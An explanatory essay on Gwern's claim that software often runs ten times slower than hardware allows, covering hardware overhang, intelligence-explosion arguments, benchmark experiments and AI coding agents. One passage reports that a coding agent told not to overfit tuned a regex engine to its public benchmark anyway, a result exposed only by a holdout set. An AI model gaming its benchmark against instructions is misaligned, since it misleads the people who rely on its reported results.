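# Gwern's "Computer Optimization: Your Computer Is Faster Than You Think"

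## What Gwern's page claims and how it bears on AI

"Computer Optimization: Your Computer Is Faster Than You Think" is a web page of links with brief notes by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes on AI, statistics and psychology. Its thesis is that "it is common to find order-of-magnitude speedups in software", especially when programmers design carefully for present-day hardware, using "end-to-end principled thinking". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Gwern is claiming that a job that now takes ten minutes could often take one on the same computer.

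The entries under that sentence vary widely, and Gwern gives very little argument to connect them. Two link to experiments that run old and new programs on old and new machines, one with programs that solve logical formulas and the other with chess programs. Another links to a brute-force search for optimal play in the video game Breakout. An entry on Twitter notes that the site stayed up after its new owner dismissed most of the staff, which is not about running time. A footnote quotes Amazon's recommended architecture for hosting WordPress, the blogging software, presumably to show how much machinery people now put behind a simple site.

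The page also includes a joke from the folklore of MIT's AI laboratory. Lisp machines were workstations that engineers there built in the 1970s to run programs in the language Lisp, and Tom Knight was one of their main designers. In the story, a novice tries to fix a broken Lisp machine by switching it off and on. Knight tells him sternly that this cannot work without some understanding of what has gone wrong. Then Knight switches the machine off and on, and it works. The joke is probably in a list about optimization because Knight, unlike the novice, understands the whole machine, and Gwern credits large speed-ups to people who understand every layer from the program down to the chip. One can also read it less kindly, as a joke about experts.

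### Constant factors and exponents

A program's running time depends on how the work grows with the size of the input (its asymptotic scaling) and on how long the code and the machine take for each unit of work (the constant factor). The 3SUM problem, which is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero, shows the effect of scaling. A program that tries every triple does work proportional to n³. A faster program sorts the list, then for each number moves two markers inward from the ends of the list, looking for a pair that cancels that number. Its total work is proportional to n². On a million numbers, the faster program needs hundreds of thousands of times fewer steps, and this ratio grows as the list gets longer.

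A programmer could instead keep the n² method but rewrite it from a slow interpreted language into machine code, arrange the numbers so that they stay in the processor's fast memory, and spread the work over all the cores. The program might run a hundred times faster, and the speedup would be roughly the same for a list of ten thousand numbers or ten million. Gwern's thesis is mostly about this kind of speedup, called a constant-factor gain.

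Theorists prize better exponents, but an exponent can improve without any user noticing. For decades researchers improved on the n² method for 3SUM only by powers of log n, and most came to believe that nobody would do better. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, reproduces a two-year-old draft that calls this belief widespread and concedes that its main support was a long record of failed attempts. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 with an algorithm that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had discovered. Vassilevska Williams (2026) later wrote that she and Alman made the proof readable, removed its reliance on randomness and strengthened it. She added that she had been trying the same approach, with other algebraic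 ingredients, for years.

The new method is faster than the old one by a factor of n^0.0008. Ignoring constant factors, it halves the running time only when n reaches 2^1250, a number with 377 digits. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so no list that long will ever exist. On a billion numbers the saving is under 2%, and the matrix algebra inside the method would almost certainly add far more time than that. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also give a randomized version for real numbers with exponent 1.998, which halves the time at n = 2^500. The result makes no program faster in practice, but it matters a great deal to theory because researchers had used the supposed hardness of 3SUM to argue that many other problems were hard.

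Gwern collects other cases of this old pattern in a companion essay, *Complexity no Bar to AI*. One is the Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, which saves time only on matrices too large for any real computer. In another, the computer scientist Donald Knuth timed two data structures on a standard network problem and found that the one with the better asymptotic guarantee ran 30–60% slower at the sizes he tested.

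How much a constant-factor speedup helps depends in turn on the exponent. The table gives the largest input a program can handle after a tenfold or thousandfold speedup, in the same time as before.

| Work grows as | Program 10× faster | Program 1,000× faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n | 10 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| n² | 3.2 times larger | 32 times larger |
| n³ | 2.2 times larger | 10 times larger |
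| 2ⁿ | 3 more items | 10 more items |

There is a further limit, which explains why Gwern insists on design "end-to-end". Speeding up one part of a program helps only in proportion to the time the program spends there. The rule carries the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Say a programmer makes 80% of the running time ten times faster. The whole program then speeds up by 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times. With an infinitely fast replacement for that 80% the figure would still be only 5. And after the first round, the untouched fifth of the original work takes up 71% of the time that remains, so further effort has to go there. To make a whole program ten times faster, somebody has to improve the code behind more than 90% of its running time. Blalock's *Tutorial*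 on performance engineering gives the practical version of the rule: find out which part is slow before trying to make anything faster.

### Hardware overhang

If ordinary software wastes nine tenths of a computer's capacity, the world's computers hold a large reserve of computing power. Writers on AI call such a reserve a hardware overhang, or compute overhang, meaning that existing computers could do far more than current algorithms get out of them. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short forum post, reports that the writer's friends gave different answers when asked what the term meant, and recommends that people define it each time or avoid it.

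One possible meaning is that programs use chips badly. A chip has a peak rate of arithmetic, and a program that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory achieves only a fraction of that rate, called its utilisation. Gwern's examples of careful engineering bear most directly on this meaning. The speedup from better use of the chip is strictly limited, because a program that already runs at 40% of peak can become at most 2.5 times faster unless somebody also finds a way to do less arithmetic.

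People also speak of an overhang when they suspect that much better algorithms exist but nobody has found them yet. LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, has an entry on "computing overhang" in this sense. Its example, from a 2010 report by the US President's science advisers, is a benchmark production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. If the 2003 program took one minute on the 2003 machine, the 1988 program would have taken a month on that machine, while the 2003 program would have taken about 17 hours on the 1988 machine. The hardware of 1988 was therefore already fast enough to solve the problem overnight with a better algorithm. This is only one benchmark, and a flattering one. The judgement is also made in hindsight, since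 nobody in 1988 could have said how much better the algorithms could get. Gwern applies the phrase "hardware overhang" to the entry on logical formulas in much this sense.

The remaining meaning of "hardware overhang" doesn't depend on waste. Training a large AI model can take far more computation than running it afterwards. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips and one running copy needs eight, the same chips can run 1,250 copies as soon as training ends. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term along these lines, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software for one. Many more such systems would soon follow the first.

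The gains from these reserves multiply. If engineers double utilisation and a better algorithm halves the arithmetic per copy, the imaginary developer can run 5,000 copies. Using one reserve can also open another. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, argues that a system needing most of the world's chips might itself find the algorithms that let thousands of successors run on the same hardware. It is responding to the argument that AI should be developed quickly, so that the most capable systems always need most of the world's chips and no sudden multiplication of copies can happen. As a sign of how much room for improvement there may be, it compares a data centre, which draws as much power as a small city, with a human, who runs on about as much as a large light bulb.

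### Gwern's step to AI

Gwern makes the connection to AI in a footnote: "AI scaling can continue even if semiconductors do not," he writes, "particularly with self-optimizing stacks". A stack is all the software between an application and the chip: libraries, compiler, operating system and drivers. In a self-optimizing stack, AI systems would rewrite the code they run on. Effective computing power would then keep growing through better software, as it had before through better chips.

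The footnote supports this by quoting John Carmack (2020), the programmer known for Doom and Quake, on Seymour Cray, the designer of early supercomputers. Cray packed circuits very densely and managed to power and cool them. Carmack said that today's data centres are "loosely coupled things" by comparison, and that if the need were pressing enough, people could build a tightly integrated machine of zetta scale (10^21 operations a second), dissipating a gigawatt in a pool of inert cooling liquid. One person replied that with 100,000 nodes some would always be failing, and nobody could reach the dead boards to replace them.

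Carmack's remark supports half of the footnote by giving a reason to think that computing could keep growing after transistors stop shrinking, through denser packing and faster connections. But he was describing a new and very expensive machine, while Gwern's thesis is about machines that people already own. Carmack also did not mention software that improves itself. The 3SUM result is better evidence that an AI system can find a new algorithm, although that algorithm would not speed up any stack.

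### Naam's objection

A self-optimizing stack suggests a feedback loop in which better software makes better AI, which writes better software. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction novelist with a background in computing, argued in 2014 posts on Charles Stross's blog that such a loop would run down. In the version on his own site, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he argues against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself to godlike intelligence almost at once. He writes that this will not happen because interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but chemists still cannot exactly simulate any molecule with more than a few electrons. Even their fastest and least accurate approximations require work proportional to the square of the problem's size.

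Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage an improvement of only 19%, the next one less, and the total improvement over the first AI would never exceed a doubling. These numbers follow if each gain is the square root of the one before. √2 is about 1.41, its square root is about 1.19, and all the gains after the initial doubling multiply to exactly 2. Naam also cites Intel, which set tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to designing better processors that then helped design the next ones. The result was Moore's law, with doublings at a roughly constant pace and no explosion.

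Naam's argument is fair and clear, and he does not deny that people could build digital minds or that such minds would matter. But his conclusion depends on the exponent. If difficulty grows as the cube, the same arithmetic has the AI topping out at 1.4 times its starting intelligence. The limit is 4 times with an exponent of 1.5, and 1,024 times with 1.1. Naam allows for this when he says that growth "very close to linearly" would be an exception. Nobody knows the exponent, or whether a single number describes the problem. Hertling's friendly reply, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), likened the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a string of probabilities that nobody can determine.

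### Gwern's reply

Gwern restates the case as a chain of premises. The tasks that matter are computationally hard, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, and small rewards stay small in the long run. The conclusion depends on every premise, and Gwern thinks all of them are weak.

The first fails when an approximate answer is good enough. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which users seldom need. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, the time to guarantee an exact answer can grow exponentially with the number of cities. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Average cases are often easy as well, which is why logistics companies solve such problems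 every day. Gwern adds that some supposed barriers are only conjectures and might fall. Several did in October 2026, including the 3SUM conjecture and the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that solving a standard class of logical formulas with n variables must take time exponential in n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows as n·log log n/√log n. This too brings no practical gain for now. With the hidden constant set to one and logarithms to base two, that exponent is at least n for formulas with 16 to 65,536 variables.

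The essay next discusses constant factors, which connect it to the list of links. Even if two agents face the same asymptotic limits, the one with well-optimized code and specialized chips can solve larger problems. Gwern argues that if optimization lets an agent double or "dectuple" the size of problem it can handle, its advantage is not slight. This argument holds for problems whose difficulty grows as n² or n³, but not for exponential ones, where a program a thousand times faster handles only ten more items.

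The same goes for added resources. Naam's model holds computing power fixed, and Gwern is right that a capable AI, or the company that owns it, could acquire more. But a thousand times more hardware is just another constant factor, and it adds the same ten items to the size of problem the AI can solve. For the hardest problems, Gwern's reply therefore depends almost entirely on approximation. That is probably enough, given how well approximation has worked on the travelling salesman problem.

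Gwern's example of rewards is competition, where small advantages add up. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The usual formula predicts that Komodo would win about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches. An AI can also have an effect through numbers alone. A program no better than a person at any task would change the world if it ran in millions of copies, even without solving any larger problem. Theorems about complexity don't apply to this effect, which is the overhang of cheap copies again.

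One of Gwern's objections does not apply to the current version of Naam's text. Gwern quotes an earlier version, in which the AI designs a successor only "70% as intelligent as itself", and replies that the AI could do better by copying itself. In Naam's revised version, each successor improves on the last, but by less each time.

All this shows that complexity theory does not cap what AI can do, but the reply leaves open how fast AI would improve. Gwern acknowledges this in the conclusion, writing that "a much more detailed analysis must be done" to derive limits from computing resources. Deriving an intelligence explosion would require the same analysis. Constant-factor gains are finite. A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings, and the next doubling may be harder to find.

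Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out what such an analysis would have to measure. In a common model, capability A grows at a rate proportional to A^r. Growth is slower than exponential if r is below 1 and exponential if r equals 1. If r is above 1, growth accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. When A is the efficiency of AI software and AI systems do the research, r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ falls as more researchers duplicate each other's work and β rises as new ideas become harder to find. Growth is therefore explosive only if λ exceeds β, and a list of past speed-ups doesn't give either number. The time each round of improvement takes also matters. If a round always takes at least some minimum time, such as the weeks needed to train a new model, growth can't reach infinity at a fixed date, however large the gain per round, although it can still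 be faster than exponential until it reaches a ceiling.

Even a loop that fell well short of this could be hard to cope with. Forethought points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

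## Case reports of large speed-ups in software

To show how much speed a simple program can leave unused, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (*Science*, 2020), took a few lines of Python that multiply two large matrices and rewrote them step by step to suit the machine. Leiserson, a computer scientist at MIT, says in an account from CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that the running time fell from about six hours to under half a second. Mytton, in *Paper notes*, gives the paper's speed-up factors as 47 for the move from Python to C and 62,806 for the whole sequence.

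Schardl (2023), *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, shows where such a factor comes from. These lecture slides by Schardl, who also co-wrote the paper, give timings from a separate run of the exercise on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

| Version | Seconds | Gain over previous version | Share of chip's peak rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 21,042 | – | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
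| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 55 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

Every version does the same arithmetic, about 69 billion multiplications and as many additions, so the gain of roughly 53,000 times is a constant factor. Python is slow at this because its interpreter checks the types of the objects at every multiplication. Translating the program into C removes that work and makes it 18 times faster. Most of the gain comes from later changes, since the C program is still almost 3,000 times slower than the last version.

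Changing the order of the loops makes the program run 6.5 times faster, even though the arithmetic stays the same. A computer stores a matrix row by row and fetches memory in short runs of neighbouring numbers. The textbook loop reads down a column of the second matrix, so it uses only one number from each run. Swapping two of the loops makes the program read along rows instead. Divide-and-conquer reduces memory fetches further by repeatedly splitting the matrices into quarters until the blocks fit in the processor's small, fast memory (the cache), where the program can use each number many times before fetching another. Vector instructions then multiply several pairs of numbers at once.

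No step contributes more than a factor of 18. The total is so large because the factors multiply. They can do so without running into Amdahl's law because the program spends practically all its time in three nested loops, which few programs do.

Schardl also moved the exercise to a newer machine with 48 cores and a peak rate about 5.5 times higher. The divide-and-conquer program ran only 1.2 times faster there, and its utilisation fell from 12.6% to 2.7%. It took 0.82 seconds with the compiler's best vector instructions and 0.052 seconds with a new inner loop that Schardl wrote by hand. Another inner loop read from the cache half as often but took 0.063 seconds, because it rearranged numbers in a part of the chip that also had to do arithmetic. Schardl suggests that this loop might be the faster of the two on the next generation of chips. Part of the gap that Gwern describes therefore reappears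 whenever the hardware changes, and even an expert has to time the alternatives to find out what will close it.

The factor of 53,000, however, is measured against a program that hardly anyone with large matrices would run, since most people who multiply matrices call a library. Intel's library took 0.41 seconds on the older machine, about the same as the best handwritten version, and about 0.30 seconds when the program called it repeatedly.

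In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, Wentworth, a former software engineer, multiplied two random 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. This took about 40 milliseconds with numpy, the usual Python library for numerical work, and 130 to 140 seconds with a plain triple loop in Python, more than 3,000 times as long. Wentworth attributes the difference to compiled code and good use of the cache, and perhaps slightly to an algorithm with a lower exponent. PyPy, a project that makes a faster Python interpreter, warns in *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) that Python is "completely unsuited" to this problem and that such a test should therefore give "very exaggerated results".

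Wentworth's other stories are more useful because they begin with code that somebody wanted to run. When he simulated a biochemical oscillator as a student, his professor advised him to book time on a supercomputer. Instead, he spent three days rewriting the program in C. The C version was about a hundred times faster and could produce the results on his laptop in an hour.

In another story, a library routine counted how often each French word appeared opposite each English word in translated sentences. It checked every possible pair of words against every sentence, which took about 90 trillion steps for 30,000 words in each language and 100,000 sentences. Going through the sentences and counting only the pairs that occur in them takes about 10 million steps. That is nine million times fewer, mostly because the original loop was so inefficient. Wentworth's rule of thumb is that efficient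 coding usually makes a program at least ten times faster, and often a hundred, while reducing the exponent in an algorithm's running time either doesn't help or makes it a thousand or more times faster.

### Breakout and Twitter

Gwern's list includes "optimal play" in Breakout, found by a search that ran for six CPU-years in an optimized simulator. The details match a TASVideos playthrough of *Arkanoid*, a Breakout-style game for Nintendo's NES console. TASVideos hosts playthroughs that people construct with software tools. Boing Boing (2019) credits this one to Stefan Roger.

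Roger began with a script that controlled an emulator, a program that imitates the console. It could try thousands of lines of play per hour, and he needed billions. So he disassembled the game's machine code and rewrote in C++ only the rules that affect play, without graphics or sound. To test the copy, he fed it the button presses from the previous record, compared its memory with the emulator's, and fixed discrepancies until the two matched. After about a year on six processor cores, the search had produced a complete game of 11 minutes and 12.57 seconds, 73 seconds shorter than the record.

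Fast code alone would not have been enough, because a ten-second level has 600 frames, and trying every combination of the controller's eight buttons on each frame would mean about 10^1445 possibilities. Roger made the program branch only where a choice matters, such as the angle of a bounce, which reduced the number to about 10^15. The search still grows exponentially with the number of bounces. If each bounce offers twelve options, a program that runs a million times faster can look only five or six bounces further ahead in the same time.

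This case is a different kind of evidence from the matrix example, because no slower program had already produced this playthrough. At the speed of Roger's first script, the search would have taken something like a million years, so he would never have started it. Fast code made a new result feasible, which may matter more than saving time on an old one, but no one can express the gain as a speedup of anything people were already doing.

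"Optimal" is also too strong. Roger searched about six of the 36 levels exhaustively and used rules of thumb to narrow the search on the others. A later playthrough on TASVideos was 15 seconds shorter. It saved 14 frames even on level 13, which Roger had searched exhaustively, perhaps because random events in the game depend on the score carried over from earlier levels. Its maker, eien86, ran an emulator on 64 cores for a month, roughly as much core time as Roger used. The emulator was slower than Roger's simulator, but eien86 searched many more paddle positions. The choice of what to search seems to have mattered more than the simulator's extra speed.

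The Twitter entry is about staffing rather than speed. Gwern writes that Elon Musk's takeover cut up to 90% of employees and contractors, and that former staff confidently predicted the site would crash within a month or two, possibly permanently. Gwern judges the predictions false but does not discuss lesser outages. A site can also run for a good while on the work of engineers who have left. If Gwern is right, the company needed fewer people to keep the site up than many former staff believed.

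### How common such gains are

These reports cannot establish Gwern's thesis that tenfold speedups are common, because they don't come from a random sample of programs. Engineers write about their large speedups but seldom about finding nothing to improve. To estimate how common large gains are, someone would have to choose programs at random, preferably weighted by the computing time they use, and give competent engineers a fixed period to work on each.

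Leiserson told MIT CSAIL that "you're not going to see" the 60,000-fold speed-up "on most applications", though he still sees substantial opportunity. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that gains from better software, algorithms and chip design will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

There are nevertheless good reasons to expect a lot of slow code. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives one, which is that programmers often solve a problem by adapting a program written for a different one. For example, a programmer who needs to recognise a spoken yes or no might take a program that recognises thousands of words and restrict its answers. If each such shortcut is 80% as efficient as a custom program, one does little harm, but twenty in a row make a program nearly 90 times slower than it could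 be, even though each programmer made a sensible decision. This is also an argument for Gwern's "end-to-end" design, since someone who looks at only one layer will find little wrong with it.

Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, lists properties that matter more than performance, including correctness, reliability, clarity and ease of maintenance, and says programmers can often gain them by giving up some performance. The fast matrix program, for example, is much harder to read than the Python one and is tailored to one family of chips.

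In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Dan Luu (2026) disagrees with performance experts who think that people should feel bad about writing slow code. Luu has himself written processor microcode and worked on the index of Microsoft's search engine Bing, but he argues that programming takes many kinds of skill and that most programmers don't know how to make software fast. Given what their employers need and what the job market rewards, it probably makes no sense for them to learn. Luu compares the slowness of typical software to the flaws in the user interfaces he can build, since both look absurd to a specialist. On this view a tenfold gap is real, but closing it often took more effort than the speed-up was worth.

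### Coding agents and the cost of optimization

Luu's main claim is that coding agents, AI systems that write, run and test programs on their own, have greatly reduced the human time and money that optimization takes. He estimates that difficult optimizations often take a thousand to a million times less human time than before. He guesses that they cost about a thousand times less, comparing the price of the AI's output with the pay of an engineer who wrote compilers for Bing. These are rough figures from experience, in a post he tried to write in half an hour.

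Even if these figures are far too high, they change which optimizations are worth doing. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on machines for one program, and $20,000 of an engineer's work would cut that by 2%. The work would take ten years to pay for itself, so a sensible manager would reject it. If the same work cost a thousandth as much, $20, it would pay for itself in four days. Luu says he used to make such judgements often, and verifying a tricky change was frequently the expensive part.

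In one experiment, Luu had an agent work for a month on a regex engine, a program that finds text matching a pattern, with access to a public benchmark suite. He told it not to overfit, meaning not to tune the engine to those particular tests, but it did. On a holdout benchmark, made up of test cases he had kept back, the engine was more than ten times slower than the best existing ones. When he told the agent that a holdout existed and that the engine did badly on it, the agent improved the engine until it roughly matched the second tier, which Luu considers extremely good by the standards of most software.

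Luu then tried the engine on searches that his own coding agent had made with ripgrep, a popular and fast search tool. While the normal search ran, another thread compiled the pattern into machine code, and the program switched to that code when it was ready. A few very simple searches became two to four times faster. The gain was about 7% on representative holdout queries of the kind meant to benefit. Separately, an agent tuned the engine to Luu's own past searches, and after one pass the engine beat standard ripgrep by 2% on later ones. Each experiment took him only minutes to set up.

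An agent therefore found little to gain in a program that experts had already tuned, and the headline figure of two to four times would have been badly misleading without the holdout. Code that no specialist has looked at should offer much more. Luu's strongest example is a program he built with AI to play the board game *Azul*. He thinks it is the best in the world by a wide margin, mainly because it is faster than its rivals. Each doubling of speed added about 100 points of Elo, a rating of playing strength computed from game results. At that rate, a program made ten times faster would win about 87% of its games against the slower version, counting a draw as half a win.

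Jamie Brandon, a performance engineer, worked through Anthropic's public take-home exercise for job applicants and then had Claude continue from where he stopped. Claude got a much better result, using some ideas that Brandon had not reached yet and others that he would never have tried without weeks to spend.

Closing the gap automatically therefore depends heavily on having a good measure. An operator who records users' requests can use them as tests, with later requests as a holdout. The tuning can still become outdated if the requests change. The program's answers also need checking. Luu warns that a model told simply to optimize will often do things that are badly wrong. In *Azul*, many of the useful changes altered how the program played, so he had to design trials to show whether it had become stronger. He supposes that people who optimize language models face the same difficulty.

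Someone also has to decide what to speed up. Luu had asked for a faster scan, so the agent worked on that. But he points out that the obvious remedy for repeated searches of the same disk is an index, a list prepared in advance of where each word occurs, so that the computer doesn't have to read through the files every time.

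## Experiments that swap old and new programs and machines

A case report measures a speed-up against whatever slow program somebody happened to start with. The two swap experiments on Gwern's list avoid this problem because they show how well newer software performs without newer hardware.

### Logical formulas

One entry is about SAT solvers, programs that look for true/false values satisfying a logical formula, or show that none exist. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared two imaginary teams. One ran solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and the other ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 server with Xeon processors. Every solver had up to 900 seconds for each of the same 200 formulas.

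The new solvers on the old computer solved 77, 98 and 106 formulas, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 71, 76 and 93. Each team solved 124 formulas in total, counting a formula as solved if any member of the team solved it. Gwern summarises this as a "~2.5× performance increase" since 2000, owed about equally to software and hardware, with software contributing slightly more.

Fichte and colleagues changed the numbers in a revised version. They checked the solvers' answers and found that zChaff, one of the old solvers, had got nine wrong. Another old solver, Grasp, had a bug in the code that reads the formulas. They replaced both with solvers from 2003. They also ran the Xeon at its base speed of 2.6 GHz instead of 3.0 GHz, because the lower speed is easier to reproduce. The table gives the number of formulas solved in the revised version.

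| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege_v3 | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| Any of these three | | 53 | 134 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |
| Any of these three | | 124 | 198 |

The best solver on each team now solves 105 instances, the averages are 92 for new software and 91 for new hardware, and the pooled count favours new hardware by 134 to 124. This is roughly a draw, though Fichte and colleagues still see a slight advantage for software. In a later survey, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) cite the experiment and write that "algorithmic progress dominates", a stronger claim than these figures support.

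Some design choices also affect the balance. The solvers used one processor core and at most 512 megabytes of memory on either machine, so the new server could not use most of its advantages. But the formulas come from a set that developers have often used to tune solvers, which may make the newer ones look better than they are, much as Luu's regex engine looked good on its public benchmark. Fichte and colleagues also left out the larger formulas from recent competitions because the old computer could not have handled them.

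Gwern's figure of 2.5 matches the growth in the number of formulas solved. In the first version, the best single solver went from 73 on the old computer to 195 on the new one, a factor of 2.7, and the pooled count went from 87 to 198, a factor of 2.3. In the revised version, the same ratios are 4.4 and 3.7, mostly because it leaves out Grasp, which had solved 73 formulas on the old computer. None of these is a ratio of speeds. If the first formula in a set takes one second and each of the others takes ten times as long as the one before, a solver with a limit of 900 seconds solves three of them. A solver a thousand times faster solves six, only twice as many. With a different set of formulas, the count might have stayed the same or risen tenfold.

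Measuring real speed ratios requires timing old and new programs on the same problems. People have done this for mixed-integer programming, a family of planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a benchmark of 1,892 such problems on which commercial solvers, with the hardware held fixed, doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That is a factor of nearly 700,000, compared with about 1,500 from Moore's law over the same period. The total probably depends on the maximum time allowed per problem, according to the paper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews a more recent comparison of solvers from about 2001 and 2020, in which the solving time for 62% of problems fell from more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds, a factor of at least 830. *Trustworthy Machine Learning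 through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speed-up since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, but this range includes faster hardware.

In the SAT results, the old solvers on the old computer solved 41 formulas on average. New hardware alone added about 50 and new software alone added about 51, so if the gains were additive, the new solvers on the new computer would solve 142, but they solved 186. Nearly a third of the total improvement therefore appears only when both are present. A division into "half software, half hardware" hides this part, which there is no obvious way to credit to either.

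Donald Knuth's solvers help to explain this. Knuth implemented several generations of SAT methods in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware, and Fichte and colleagues ran them on both computers. The oldest method guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It solved six formulas on the 1999 computer and no more than that on the 2019 one. The newer method, which took over around 2000, analyses each contradiction and adds a rule forbidding the combination of guesses that caused it, so that the search doesn't repeat the mistake. Knuth's version of this method did benefit from the newer computer, solving 98 formulas on it compared with 30 on the older one.

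Newer software can also do worse on old machines. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, a solver competition, and came within one formula of the best result on the 2019 computer. On the 1999 computer it solved only 72 formulas, far fewer than the other new solvers and fewer than the 83 solved by MiniSat, a solver from 2008. The 2019 version of the solver Lingeling solved 67 on the old computer, while its 2013 version solved 85. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation. They saw no sign that MapleSat19 ran out of memory, and suspect data structures that rely on large caches and heavy tuning for modern hardware. If so, part of the apparent progress in software between 2008 and 2019 was adaptation to the computers of 2019.

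### Chess

Gwern's other entry is about chess. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the forum user Hippke worked out how little computing power a modern program would have needed to play as well as Kasparov. Hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, which search ahead through possible moves and score the positions they reach. It needed about 68 million instructions per second (MIPS) to match Kasparov's Elo rating of 2850. A 486 desktop processor sold in 1994 manages about 70 MIPS.

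Hippke estimated how well Stockfish would play on a 486 without using one. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish could search in a game, and had it play slower versions of itself and a series of older programs to obtain ratings. Old benchmark results gave the number of positions that a processor of a given year could search. Hippke puts the error in the computing estimates at perhaps 20% and certainly under 50%, which hardly matters when the claim is about factors of ten.

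Memory is a more serious concern, because Hippke held it constant. Chess programs keep a table of positions they have already analysed, and several commenters pointed out that modern programs are designed for a much larger table than old ones had. Stockfish's default is 128 megabytes, which Hippke says was possible but uncommon on 486-era machines. He adds that table size affects playing strength by only a few Elo points. If that also holds at very low speeds, the difference in memory does not undermine the result.

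Hippke interprets the result as a hardware overhang of two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years, and expects future algorithms to improve the use of today's hardware by a similar factor. The experiment supports the first claim for chess, but the second is an extrapolation from that one game. Hippke found that the gap shrinks on the even slower processors of the 1980s, since no algorithm can do much with so little computing power, and says that other problems may hit similar limits.

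A 1994 computer could have run Stockfish 8, but it is also unclear whether anyone that year could have written it. Opening books, endgame tables and the rules a program uses to judge positions can come from large computers playing or analysing enormous numbers of games. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, wanted experiments to leave out any such knowledge that an older team lacked the computing power to produce, because otherwise researchers might credit human research with gains that hardware made possible.

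Christiano's main objection, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), is the one that MapleSat19 suggests. He divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. To separate the last from the first, he proposed two matches and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment:

- Run the old program on the hardware of its day, and find how little computing the new program needs to beat it.
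- Run the new program on the hardware of its day, and find how much computing the old program needs to beat it.

Suppose the new program wins the first match with 1% of the old hardware, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to win the second. Then the software is 100 times better at the job the old program was made for, and adaptation accounts for another factor of 100. Christiano adds that the first match understates progress if people have stopped working on software for small machines.

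Hippke's 2020 experiment, which Gwern had brought to Christiano's attention, is roughly the first match. The second was hard to run. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke set Stockfish against Rebel 6, a program from a series that was among the strongest from 1980 to 2005. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that it is stronger but not by how much. From the programs' published ratings, Hippke expected only one draw in about 2,200 games.

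Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, the number of positions a good desktop processor could search per second rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million. A factor of 32 is five doublings and a factor of 8 is three, so software contributed five of the eight doublings, or a little over 60%. Software efficiency doubled about every 19 months and hardware speed about every 32.

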